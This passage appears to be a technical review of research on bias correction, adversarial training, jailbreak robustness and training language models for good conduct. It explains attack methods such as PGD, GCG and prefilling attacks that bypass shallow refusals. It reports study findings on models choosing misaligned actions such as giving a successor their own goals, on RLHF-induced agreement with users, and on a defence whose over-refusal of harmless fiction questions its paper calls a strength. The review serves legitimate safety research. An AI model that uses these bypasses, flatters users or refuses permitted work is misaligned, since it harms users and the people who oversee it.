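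Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four anti-bias prompts on real résumés. The prompts kept the gap in interview rates near zero in simple tests. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, Mistral Small 24B's racial gap rose from 2% to 11%, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6% to 9%.

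The gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing the language about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. Having the three commercial models reason before deciding removed the gaps, but they returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For that test, the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone.

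Reading the models' reasoning would not have exposed the problem. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed, and its explanations never mentioned race or gender.

Karvonen and Marks also tried changing the model's activations. They averaged the activations for two groups, *r*<sub>+</sub> and *r*<sub>−</sub>, and took the difference between the averages. After rescaling, this gave a direction *u* of length 1. They then replaced each activation *v* with *v′*:

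$$b=\tfrac12\big(\langle r_+,u\rangle+\langle r_-,u\rangle\big),\qquad v'=v-\big(\langle v,u\rangle-b\big)u$$

The brackets ⟨ ⟩ denote how far a vector extends along *u*. If the two groups average 3 and 1, then *b* is 2, and the edit sets every candidate's value along *u* to 2 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. A prompt that tells the model to disregard race leaves the information available, while the edit removes the part of it along *u*.

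The researchers applied the edit for both race and gender, at every layer and for every token. The edit requires no training. In a model with 40 layers and 5,120 numbers per activation, the race and gender directions together contain about 410,000 numbers, which is small even for a LoRA adapter.

In the four open models the researchers edited, the gaps fell to under 1% in most tests and stayed below 2.5% in all of them. The edit also worked when the only hint of race in a résumé was membership of a college's alumni group, although the researchers had found the directions using short invented profiles. Mistral Small's score on the MMLU knowledge test fell by 0.1 points and Gemma-2 27B's by 0.5, but Gemma-3 12B's fell by 3.7. Setting the value to zero instead of the midpoint severely damaged the Gemma-3 models.

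The tests covered only Black and white candidates and only men and women, and most scenarios had no detailed job description. The edit also requires access to the model's activations, so an employer using a closed model can't apply it. That employer can still run Karvonen and Marks's test by changing the names on real résumés and comparing decisions under the exact prompt it plans to use.

### Does an earlier correction survive?

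If a developer could remove bias from a base model once, every company that adapted the model would benefit. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* using RoBERTa, a small language model. They fine-tuned it as a classifier to identify people's occupations from online biographies and, separately, to detect toxic comments.

In one study, researchers removed the directions associated with bias from a model's word embeddings before fine-tuning it. This reduced the bias they measured in the base model but hardly changed the fine-tuned classifier, which was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a biography that had used "he" as from one that had used "she". A model with no pretraining had much the same disparities between occupations.

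The fine-tuning data explained far more of the bias than the base model's bias did. In the occupation task, a 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies for an occupation was associated with a 6.5% increase in the ratio of women's to men's recognition rates. A large reduction in the base model's bias was associated with a change of only 0.5% in that ratio.

But balancing the numbers of "he" and "she" biographies barely helped either. Rebalancing works on Waterbirds because one known cue causes the problem. The biographies had no pronouns left, so the classifier was probably relying on many small differences in wording. Deleting every mention of a social group from the comments reduced bias only in models without pretraining. The pretrained model classified the word "gay" on its own as toxic, and Steed and colleagues suspect that it had learned this from abusive uses of the word on the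 web.

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021) were more optimistic in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned a model on one task with an objective that reduced bias, then on another task without that objective, and concluded that the approach was promising. Steed and colleagues see this as compatible with their results, since both suggest that fine-tuning can partly overwrite what a model learned earlier. If so, later fine-tuning on biased data could also overwrite the correction.

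Prompting doesn't change the weights, so the base model's bias is more likely to persist. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) measured how much more often four models chose an occupation when a sentence contained "he" instead of "she". Across 40 occupations, the differences in plain next-word prediction and in prompted answers had a correlation of at least 0.94 for every model. None of the prompts they tried reduced bias consistently across models, tasks and social groups. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024) also reports a strong correlation, even when the prompt told the model to be fair.

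However, correlation measures whether the pattern of bias stays the same, not how large the bias is. If a prompt halved the bias for every occupation, the correlation would still be 1. Llama 3 70B's average bias fell from 22% in next-word prediction to 10% with a plain prompt, a large improvement that the correlation doesn't reflect.

These results are compatible because the models were adapted in different ways. Steed and colleagues updated a small model's weights on a large labelled dataset, while Sivakumar and colleagues changed only the input to much larger models. A company that fine-tunes a classifier should concentrate on its own training data and final tests. If it only prompts a model, it depends much more on what the model's developer did. There is little evidence on the common case in between, a large chat model with a LoRA adapter, though the earlier PEFT results show that tuning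 can change fairness unintentionally.

### Adding a penalty during fine-tuning

A company that fine-tunes anyway can put the property it wants into the training objective. Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Trust*, did this for fairness, privacy and two kinds of robustness. For fairness, they predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 and added a penalty to the usual loss:

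$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)+\lambda\,(a_i-\bar a)\,f(x_i)\Big]$$

Here *a* is 1 for one sex and 0 for the other, and *ā* is its average. The penalty rises when the model predicts high incomes more often for the group coded 1. As written, it keeps falling if the model starts to favour the other group, so the developer has to choose λ by checking the actual gap between the groups.

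For adversarial robustness, the model was trained on both normal sentences and versions altered to cause mistakes. To prepare it for unfamiliar styles of writing, random noise was added to the word embeddings. For privacy, training used DP-SGD, which limits each example's influence on the weights and adds noise to the updates.

The main question was whether a large model could learn these properties from a smaller one. A 14-million-parameter model labelled the data, and a 410-million-parameter model was trained on those labels. The table shows whether the larger model was more trustworthy than the smaller one.

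| Property | No penalty | Penalty on the small model only | Penalty on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | No | No | Yes |
| Robustness to unfamiliar styles | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adversarial robustness | Yes | No | Yes |
| Privacy | No | No | No |

Training the larger model on labels from a smaller, fairer model made it fairer, but it became fairer than the smaller model only when its own training also included a penalty. Fairness and adversarial robustness improved by up to 3 percentage points, which for fairness meant a 60% smaller gap between the sexes. Accuracy on these two tasks fell by at most 1.5 points. The result for adversarial robustness was less stable and disappeared when the smaller model had 70 million parameters.

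The larger model's privacy improved when both models had a privacy penalty, but it remained worse than the smaller model's. The researchers gave each model the beginning of an email from its training data and measured how much of the rest it reproduced. The larger model's rate was 45% without a penalty, 44% when only the smaller model had one and 26% when both did. In the last case, the smaller model's rate was 14%. Larger models tend to memorise more, and a privacy penalty on one model doesn't protect the separate data used to train another.

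The fairness penalty adds almost no computation, because it uses a prediction the model has already made. Training on an altered copy of every sentence roughly doubles the computation, even when the copies come from a ready-made dataset, as they did here. Both are practical in a short fine-tuning run, but the largest model in these experiments had only a billion parameters, and the fairness and robustness tasks were simple classification.

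## Must robustness to adversarial inputs be trained in from the start?

The altered sentences that Pawelczyk and colleagues trained on came from a ready-made dataset, so they were the same whatever the model had learned. A real attacker searches for the alteration that does the most damage to a particular model. Liu and colleagues describe the result, an adversarial input, as containing carefully crafted noise that people can't perceive but that changes the model's prediction. With images, researchers usually let the attacker change each colour value, which ranges from 0 to 255, by at most 4 or 8. Changes that small can reduce an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 95% to zero.

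The usual defence is adversarial training, which trains the model on the worst altered version of each input. Finding these versions takes most of the compute, so developers have a strong reason to wait until the model is finished and use adversarial training only in a short fine-tuning run.

### The price of attacking the model at every update

The fast gradient sign method attacks an image *x* in a single step:

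$$x' = x+\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f(x;\theta),y)\big)$$

The gradient shows whether each colour value should go up or down to raise the loss, and the method moves every value by the full ε in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a stronger attack, takes *K* smaller steps of size α. It recomputes the gradient each time and cuts the total change δ back to the allowed range:

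$$\delta\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}\big(\delta+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta\,\ell(f(x+\delta;\theta),y)),\,-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon\big)$$

Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the whole network, about as much work as an ordinary update of the weights. The *K* steps and the update that follows therefore take *K* + 1 of these pairs instead of one, as *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) states. With *K* = 7, training takes about eight times the compute.

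The rule slightly overstates the cost. As in the earlier cost estimate, a search step takes only two-thirds as much compute as an ordinary update, so adversarial training costs

$$1+\frac{2K}{3}$$

times as much as ordinary training, or 5.7 times for seven steps. Shafahi and colleagues' timings fall between the two estimates, at 780 minutes for ordinary training and 5,418 for the seven-step version, which is 6.9 times as long. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, counted a factor of nine for their ten-step version. The formula gives 7.7, and the rest goes on a loss function that also processes the clean image.

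"Free" adversarial training avoids most of the extra computation. A backward pass that computes the gradients for the weights can also produce the gradient for the image, so Shafahi and colleagues used each pass to update both. Because this allows only one attack step per backward pass, they trained on each batch eight times in a row to build up a stronger attack, and made an eighth as many passes through the dataset.

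Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, returned to the single-step attack but started it from a random point within the allowed range. Each epoch (one pass through the training data) then takes about as much computation as two ordinary ones. They also used techniques from fast-training competitions, which speed up every method. The table shows results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes, with changes of up to 8.

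| Experiment | Training method | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, attacked images | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | Ordinary | 95.0% | 0% | 780 |
| | Seven steps | 87.3% | 45.5% | 5,418 |
| | "Free", eight repeats | 86.0% | 46.3% | 785 |
| Wong and colleagues | Seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |
| | Single step, random start | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |
| | Single step, no random start | 85.2% | 0% | 12 |
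| | Single step, random start, larger step | 86.1% | 0% | 12 |

Wong and colleagues describe the single-step method as being as effective as PGD training. That is true compared with the older published results, but when both methods used the same fast techniques, training with seven steps gave 4.6 points more robustness than training with one.

The last two rows show a failure called catastrophic overfitting. In one run described in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), accuracy against a ten-step attack suddenly collapsed around the 13th epoch, while accuracy against the single-step attack jumped. The model had overfitted to the weaker attack. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) summarises a common explanation, that the model learns to make its gradient useless as a guide for the attacker. The damaging changes to the input still exist,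 and an attack with more steps finds them.

An early sign of this problem appeared in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), which first applied adversarial training to ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. Some of the trained models classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones. The attack used the true label to compute its changes to each image, and the models had learned to infer the label from those changes.

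Developers can detect the collapse by testing against a multi-step attack during training. Stopping early saved one of Wong and colleagues' failed runs. The model reached 40% accuracy on attacked images, but only 71% on clean ones. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) lists several later fixes and concludes that they don't adequately explain why the collapse happens. *SORA* (2026) still treats avoiding the collapse as a requirement for a new method.

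### Could more compute solve the problem?

Bartoldson and colleagues trained more than 200 CIFAR-10 classifiers to find out how robustness depends on the number of parameters *N* and the number of training images *D*. For ideal synthetic images, their fitted formula for the loss is

$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}}+0.48$$

Because the exponents are small, ten times as much compute removes only about a quarter of the loss above 0.48, even with the best split between *N* and *D*. Increasing *N* and *D* cannot reduce the loss below 0.48, which corresponds to a ceiling of about 90% accuracy on attacked images under the paper's conversion from loss to accuracy.

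Their best model reached 73.7%, up from the previous record of 71.1%. Although it only sorts thumbnails into ten classes, it needed more than 10²¹ FLOP, roughly a twentieth of the compute of the 6.9-billion-parameter language model in the earlier cost example. They estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ FLOP, which is 2,000 times the estimate for Grok 4 and would cost about $1.6 trillion at the $2.35 contract price.

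This figure is an extrapolation across nine orders of magnitude, and the human standard is also uncertain. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that their best model had got wrong. Their average score was 90.5%, assuming that people would classify all the other images correctly. The attack had changed 727 images so much that they no longer clearly matched their labels. Excluding those images raises the model's score to 79.5% and the human score to 96.5%, which still leaves a large gap. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress will require better algorithms and architectures, as well as attacks that leave the label valid.

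### Fine-tuning an image encoder for 0.2% of the compute

OpenAI's CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which place a picture and its description close together in the same space. It can classify a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog", without any training on that task. Other developers have built on CLIP's image encoder. LLaVA, for example, connects it to a language model that answers questions about pictures, so an attacker who can fool the encoder can also fool LLaVA.

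The first method for hardening the encoder, TeCoA, fine-tunes it with adversarial training on ImageNet's labels. This distorts how it represents things that aren't among those labels. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, proposed a method called FARE that uses no labels. It finds the altered image *z* that moves the encoder's output furthest from the original encoder's output for the clean image, then trains the encoder φ to undo the move:

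$$\min_\phi\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x_i)\big\|_2^2$$

Because the new encoder gives nearly the same output for clean images, it can replace the old one in LLaVA without any training of the language model.

Schlarmann and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning for two epochs on ImageNet, with ten attack steps, took about 0.2% of the compute for training CLIP. This is consistent with the number of images processed. Two epochs are 2.6 million images, equivalent to 28 million at eleven passes each, while CLIP's training used 12.8 billion.

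On 13 image datasets not used in fine-tuning, the original encoder averaged 73.1% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack. FARE, trained against changes of up to 4, scored 61.1% on clean images and 32.4% under attack, while TeCoA scored 54.2% and 31.9%. Training FARE against changes of up to 2 raised clean accuracy to 67.0% but reduced accuracy against changes of 4 to 20.5%, so a company has to choose how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness.

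The protection was much better against attacks that try to make LLaVA produce a particular text, such as a link to a fraudulent website. All 150 attempts succeeded with the original encoder, and none succeeded with either encoder trained against changes of 4. However, hardening the encoder doesn't train the language model to refuse harmful requests. Even without an attack on the image, LLaVA with FARE gave harmful answers to 13 of 40 harmful prompts, about as many as with the original encoder.

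### Robustness from pretraining

In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) suspected that fine-tuning on ImageNet made the encoders overfit to that dataset. They trained a new CLIP-style image encoder, ΔCLIP, against attacks from the start. The table compares ΔCLIP with encoders fine-tuned by the two methods to resist changes of up to 4, the same limit as in the test. The last two rows show LLaVA's accuracy on questions about pictures.

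| Test | Original CLIP | TeCoA | FARE | ΔCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, clean | 76.6% | 74.9% | 70.8% | 74.8% |
| ImageNet, attacked | 0% | 42.5% | 35.4% | 60.0% |
| Car models, clean | 79.4% | 37.8% | 63.8% | 91.7% |
| Car models, attacked | 0% | 8.5% | 12.7% | 88.0% |
| Satellite images, clean | 61.4% | 22.5% | 18.2% | 37.8% |
| Satellite images, attacked | 0% | 6.5% | 11.1% | 5.0% |
| Questions about pictures, clean | 71.5% | 61.8% | 66.4% | 74.8% |
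| Questions about pictures, attacked | 0.3% | 31.3% | 30.5% | 59.6% |

ΔCLIP kept most of the original's ordinary accuracy and was far more robust on everything except satellite images. But it's a larger network than the others, takes more detailed images and learned from a bigger dataset with better captions. Part of its lead on cars probably comes from the data, since an ordinary CLIP model trained on different web images also scores 89.6% on clean car images. ΔCLIP's 88% under attack is still remarkable, because better data alone wouldn't make a model robust.

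Wang and colleagues saved compute by starting with small images and weak attacks. The encoder trained on 5.12 billion samples at low resolution with two attack steps, then 512 million at medium resolution with three, and 128 million at high resolution with four. Based on the number of image patches processed at each stage, the run took about 2.7 times as much compute as it would have without the attacks. Wang and colleagues say that adversarial training often adds five to ten times the compute. Even so, the run took hundreds of times as much compute as FARE.

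This leaves open whether robustness has to be trained in from the start or whether FARE had too little data and training. Adversarial fine-tuning on billions of varied images would help settle the question, but it would take far more than 0.2% of the original training compute. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) tries to improve low-compute fine-tuning in another way, by guiding it with better text.

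One experiment suggests that adversarial training works better when the image encoder is already robust. Wang and colleagues also attacked LLaVA while training it to follow instructions about pictures. With the ordinary CLIP encoder, this ruined the model. With the robustly pretrained ΔCLIP, it raised question-answering accuracy under attacks of up to 8 from 41.1% to 52.4%, though clean accuracy fell from 74.8% to 69.5%. This second stage, which used LoRA, took a day and a half on 32 GPUs, so an organisation that can't afford robust pretraining could still add to the robustness of an encoder that someone else has trained.

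### Attacking a language model without searching for words

The methods for images don't carry over directly to text. A gradient can show an attacker how to nudge a token's embedding, but the nudged vector usually matches no real token. So the attacker has to swap in actual tokens, run the model on each candidate and keep the best. A search that tries 500 candidates at each of 500 steps needs 250,000 forward passes to produce one training example.

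Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, skip this search and attack the embeddings themselves. Their method adds a loss on ordinary data to keep the model useful:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f(e(x)+\delta;\theta),\,y\big)\Big]+\mathbb{E}\;\ell\big(f(x_u;\theta),\,y_u\big)$$

Here *e*(*x*) is the embedded harmful request, *y* is a safe reply, and *x*<sub>u</sub> and *y*<sub>u</sub> are an ordinary request and its answer. Models trained this way also resisted attacks made of real text, even though no user could type the attacked input. Xhonneux and colleagues describe the attack as orders of magnitude more efficient than searching over text.

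Latent adversarial training moves the attack deeper into the network. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) treats the model as two parts, *f*, which turns the text into activations, and *g*, which turns the activations into an answer. The attack adds a limited change δ between the two. In the targeted version, δ pushes the model away from a harmless reply *y* and towards a harmful one *ỹ*, while training pushes back:

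$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,y\big)-\ell\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big)$$

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives full settings for adversarial training: 500 training steps, with 16 attack steps in each, and LoRA at rank 64. Each attack is reused for four updates of the LoRA weights. Per parameter and token, the 16 attack steps take 4 FLOP each, or 64 in total, and the four updates take 16 in total, so training takes five times as much compute as the updates alone. With a new attack for every update, it would take 17 times as much.

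Adversarial fine-tuning is cheap even if it costs five times as much as ordinary fine-tuning. For an 8-billion-parameter model and batches of 16 examples with 300 tokens each, the whole run would take about one H100-hour and cost less than $4. Pretraining is the largest expense, and using a 16-step attack throughout it would multiply its cost by almost twelve.

It's also unclear what such pretraining would teach a language model. An image of a horse should be labelled a horse from the start of training, but a language model in ordinary pretraining learns to predict whatever text comes next, even if it is harmful. Developers usually introduce refusals only later, so waiting until fine-tuning to train resistance to jailbreaks probably sacrifices less than waiting to train robustness in an image encoder.

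### Narrow attacks and needless refusals

A language model can also become robust only to the kind of attack it saw in training. *MixAT* (2025) reports that training on embedding attacks alone, or on a limited set of text attacks alone, generalises poorly, and that training on both made models significantly more robust. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) finds that methods that always push the model towards a fixed harmful answer produce failures too similar to represent real jailbreaks, so its method searches for varied failures instead.

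*CHASE* (2026) trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning to rewrite harmful requests, and a second model to resist it. The second model's robustness carried over to other kinds of attack. The paper criticises earlier work for testing on the same attacks used in training. It applies this criticism to the method of Xhonneux and colleagues, although they did report robustness to text attacks.

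The CHASE model's robustness came with over-refusal. It often refused harmless XSTest questions about fiction, role-play and games, because many jailbreaks use the same framing. The paper presents this as a strength of the defence. A bank might agree, but a company selling a writing assistant would not want it to refuse harmless questions about fiction.

*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) describes a variant of latent adversarial training that uses no harmful examples. It trains on 66 statements from personality research, 75 times fewer examples than the standard method, and takes minutes on one GPU. The paper reports near-zero success rates for plain harmful requests and five kinds of jailbreak, with no loss on standard benchmarks. Those benchmarks contain few harmless questions that sound dangerous, so good scores on them don't rule out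 over-refusal.

*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason through the unsafe meanings of a request without letting them determine its answer. The model refused fewer harmless requests than one trained with an earlier reasoning-based method, and it was more resistant to attacks on its reasoning. But reinforcement learning costs far more than a short LoRA run.

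Comparisons between finished models also suggest that a model can be safe without refusing too much. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones. Airavata refused 41% of harmless requests and still complied with 12% of harmful ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused almost no harmless requests but complied with 30% of harmful ones.

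These models differ in their data and training, which could hide a trade-off within each model. A developer who makes one model more cautious may still see the two rates move together, as happened with several safety prompts. Developers should therefore test a model before and after adversarial fine-tuning, using harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks and types of attack not used in the training.

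## Should training for good conduct begin before fine-tuning?

Developers usually wait until after pretraining to teach a language model to refuse harmful requests and otherwise behave well. In 2026, several groups tried putting examples of good conduct into the pretraining or midtraining data instead. If this data must be present from the first token, developers can use it only in a new model. Adding it near the end of training would cost much less, if that works.

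### The case for waiting

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, is an early example of how little compute post-training could take. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the largest version took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of supervised fine-tuning and 60 of reinforcement learning, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. One petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together used 1.8% as much compute as pretraining. On H100s, at the useful rate and median price in the earlier examples, those two stages would cost about $13,000 today, and pretraining about $740,000. The ratio no longer holds for post-training as a whole, because developers now use far more compute for reinforcement learning.

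*LIMA* (2023) offered a reason why so little training might be enough. Its "superficial alignment hypothesis" holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment (training a model to behave as its developers want) mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should do, and the LIMA team collected just 1,000. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that such studies show only that a small intervention can align a model to some degree, and leave open how much of alignment is superficial.

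Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to make the idea measurable. For a task *T*, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_{P}\{\mathrm{len}(P):\ \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

This is the length of the shortest program *P* that uses the model to reach the score. The program includes whatever the adaptation needs, such as a prompt, a LoRA adapter or the fine-tuning examples. On this reading, the hypothesis is that many hard tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested mathematics, translation and instruction-following on models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. For some tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, was enough for strong performance. Before post-training,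 a model's best performance could require a program of gigabytes, and post-training shortened it by several orders of magnitude.

None of the three tasks concerns safety. The measure also leaves out the work of finding the program, and even a short program may take a lot of work to find. If a program of a few kilobytes can install a behaviour, another of similar size may be able to remove it.

*Represented but misread* (2026) found that, from the middle layers onward, post-training mainly affected the activations at positions after a text, not those at the words of the text itself. This fits the idea that post-training changes how a model uses what it has already learned. The paper also cites a finding that the gains from post-training keep growing as developers add more data, which complicates this hypothesis.

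### Shallow refusals

*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that safety taught only in post-training is fragile. Earlier researchers undid it by fine-tuning on as few as ten harmful examples. Others found that this training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. The model learns to open with an apology, and if the response opens differently, the training has little effect on what follows.

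Their own tests show how large this effect can be. They pretrained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and gave it ordinary post-training that included standard safety data. The model refused nearly all plain harmful requests. But it complied with 64% of the requests under an attack called prefilling, in which they supplied the first 20 characters of a harmful answer and let the model continue.

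Ji and colleagues, whom Li, Tang and colleagues cite, theorise that the smaller a dataset is, the more easily further training erases what the model learned from it. This would explain the fragility, because safety data is tiny next to pretraining data, so later training pulls the model back towards its behaviour after pretraining. That is an argument for putting good conduct into the pretraining data. But the fragility could also come from the kind of safety examples used. If every refusal in the training data starts at the first word, the model never practises stopping halfway through an answer, and a developer could correct that in post-training.

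### Preference training and the habit of saying yes

Post-training can also make some properties worse. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained four models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 examples from a public dataset of human preferences. They used supervised fine-tuning followed by either reinforcement learning or DPO, updated every weight, and tested the models before and after.

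| Property | Test | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Machine ethics | Does the model recognise that an action is wrong? | 31% better |
| Stereotypes | Does it agree with a stereotype? | 150% worse |
| Truthfulness | Multiple-choice TruthfulQA | 25% worse |
| Privacy | Does it reveal a secret the user has just told it to keep? | 12% worse |
| Toxicity | Does it continue a text offensively? | No clear change |

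The bias score rose from under 0.4 to over 0.8, mostly during the supervised stage. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju suggest that the model learned to agree with whatever the user states because people prefer answers that agree with them.

The same tendency to answer "yes" could explain the gain in ethics. The ethics test asks whether an action is against human morality, and all 983 actions in it are wrong, so "yes" is always the right answer. The two largest effects in the table, the gain in ethics and the loss on stereotypes, may therefore both come from this tendency rather than from any change in what the model learned about either subject.

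Toxicity changed little because supervised fine-tuning on the answers people preferred still taught the model some toxic language. A toxicity detector flagged 5.7% of those answers, compared with 8.6% of the answers people rejected.

These results mean that a developer can't expect general preference data to improve a property nobody considered when choosing between the answers. They aren't an argument for starting earlier, since the same preferences would probably teach the same habits at any stage.

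### Documents about well-behaved AI

Web text contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model trained on them and then told that it is an AI assistant might predict that it will act the same way. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of pretraining data and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data.

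One model was trained on ordinary data, and another on data filtered to remove most discussion of AI. Two more were trained on the ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news reports, lectures and science fiction. For one of these models, the documents described AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations, and for the other, they described systems behaving badly.

The test had 4,174 questions with two possible actions each. In one question, the model is designing its own successor and can give it either the developers' goals or its own. The synthetic documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, and the researchers held back the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any post-training.

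| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The fall on the held-out questions suggests that the model did more than memorise the right choices. However, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions in the same format, and choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well throughout a long task.

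All four models then had the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. Under a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with ordinary data still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with good examples. But this wasn't a fair comparison of early and late training, because the safety data in post-training covered misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the synthetic documents covered deception and power-seeking. Post-training on the same subjects as the documents might have closed much of the gap.

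After post-training, the model that had been trained on text about badly behaved AI made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary data, which went against the simple theory. Tice and colleagues think early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to correct in post-training.

For a developer on a budget, the researchers' most useful result is that adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI late in training came close to including them throughout. They continued pretraining the finished ordinary model for just 1 billion tokens, half of them from such documents. After post-training, and without the special system prompt, this model chose the bad action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen ten times as many synthetic tokens throughout training.

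The late version also lost less ability. Across seven standard tests, the average score was 49% with ordinary data, 47% with the late documents and 45% with documents throughout. Tice and colleagues call the loss minimal, but with documents throughout, the score on school science questions fell from 85% to 74%. They could train only one model of each kind, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

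### Starting after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied the starting point more systematically. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Three models trained on only safe text for the first 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens, then on a mixture that also contained harmful passages rewritten with an explanation of the danger, and harmful requests paired with refusals. A fourth model trained only on safe text. Some runs also inserted a special warning token at random points in harmful passages.

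With ordinary text generation, switching at 20% or 60% gave the safest models both before and after instruction training. After further harmless fine-tuning on school mathematics, switching at about 20% worked best. Before instruction training, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four.

The ranking changed with SafeBeam, a method that keeps ten candidate continuations and repeatedly drops the half that the model predicts are most likely to lead to the warning token. Starting at 0% was then generally best, presumably because the model had more training in linking the token to harmful text. SafeBeam would make generation take about ten times as much compute, since the model extends ten candidates instead of one.

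A model that switches earlier also sees more safety data, so timing and quantity change together. Sam and colleagues reply that more data didn't consistently make the models safer. Quantity therefore probably isn't the whole explanation, but a cleaner test would give every model the same amount. Average scores on seven ability tests ranged only from 35.6% to 37.2%, so at this size the starting point had little effect on ability.

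### A safety verdict after every passage

Li, Tang and colleagues developed Safety Reflection Pretraining, which splits each pretraining document into passages of up to about 100 words. A small classifier labels each passage "Safe" or "Unsafe", and the label goes straight after the passage. The document ends after an "Unsafe" label. The model learns to predict these labels along with the rest of the text. When it later answers a user, it labels its own text at regular intervals and stops if the label is "Unsafe".

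They argue that safe data alone is not enough. In an artificial world of invented drugs, they removed every statement about how to cause a harmful outcome. A small model could still work out some of the answers from ordinary facts about side effects, and it gave them 31% of the time when the start of its response was prefilled. Adding the verdicts reduced this to 8%.

On real text, they compared a model that met the verdicts only in post-training with one that met them in both stages. Both had 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of pretraining. The researchers first checked how well each model recognised unsafe responses, using two standard measures:

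$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{unsafe responses flagged}}{\text{all unsafe responses}},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{\text{unsafe responses flagged}}{\text{all responses flagged}}$$

Adding the verdicts to pretraining raised recall from 80.35% to 91.22% but lowered precision from 97.75% to 94.89%. In a test with 1,000 unsafe responses, the model would miss 88 instead of 197, while its false alarms would rise from about 18 to 49. Most responses in a real service are harmless, so false alarms would make up a larger share of the flags there. The verdicts didn't seem to make the model less helpful on 300 ordinary requests, although such requests are a weak test of over-refusal. A judge rated 96% of its responses as helpful, compared with 94% for a model without the verdicts.

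The next table shows how often attacks produced a harmful answer. GCG automatically searches for a string of text that, when added to a request, makes a model comply. The researchers ran it on two sets of requests.

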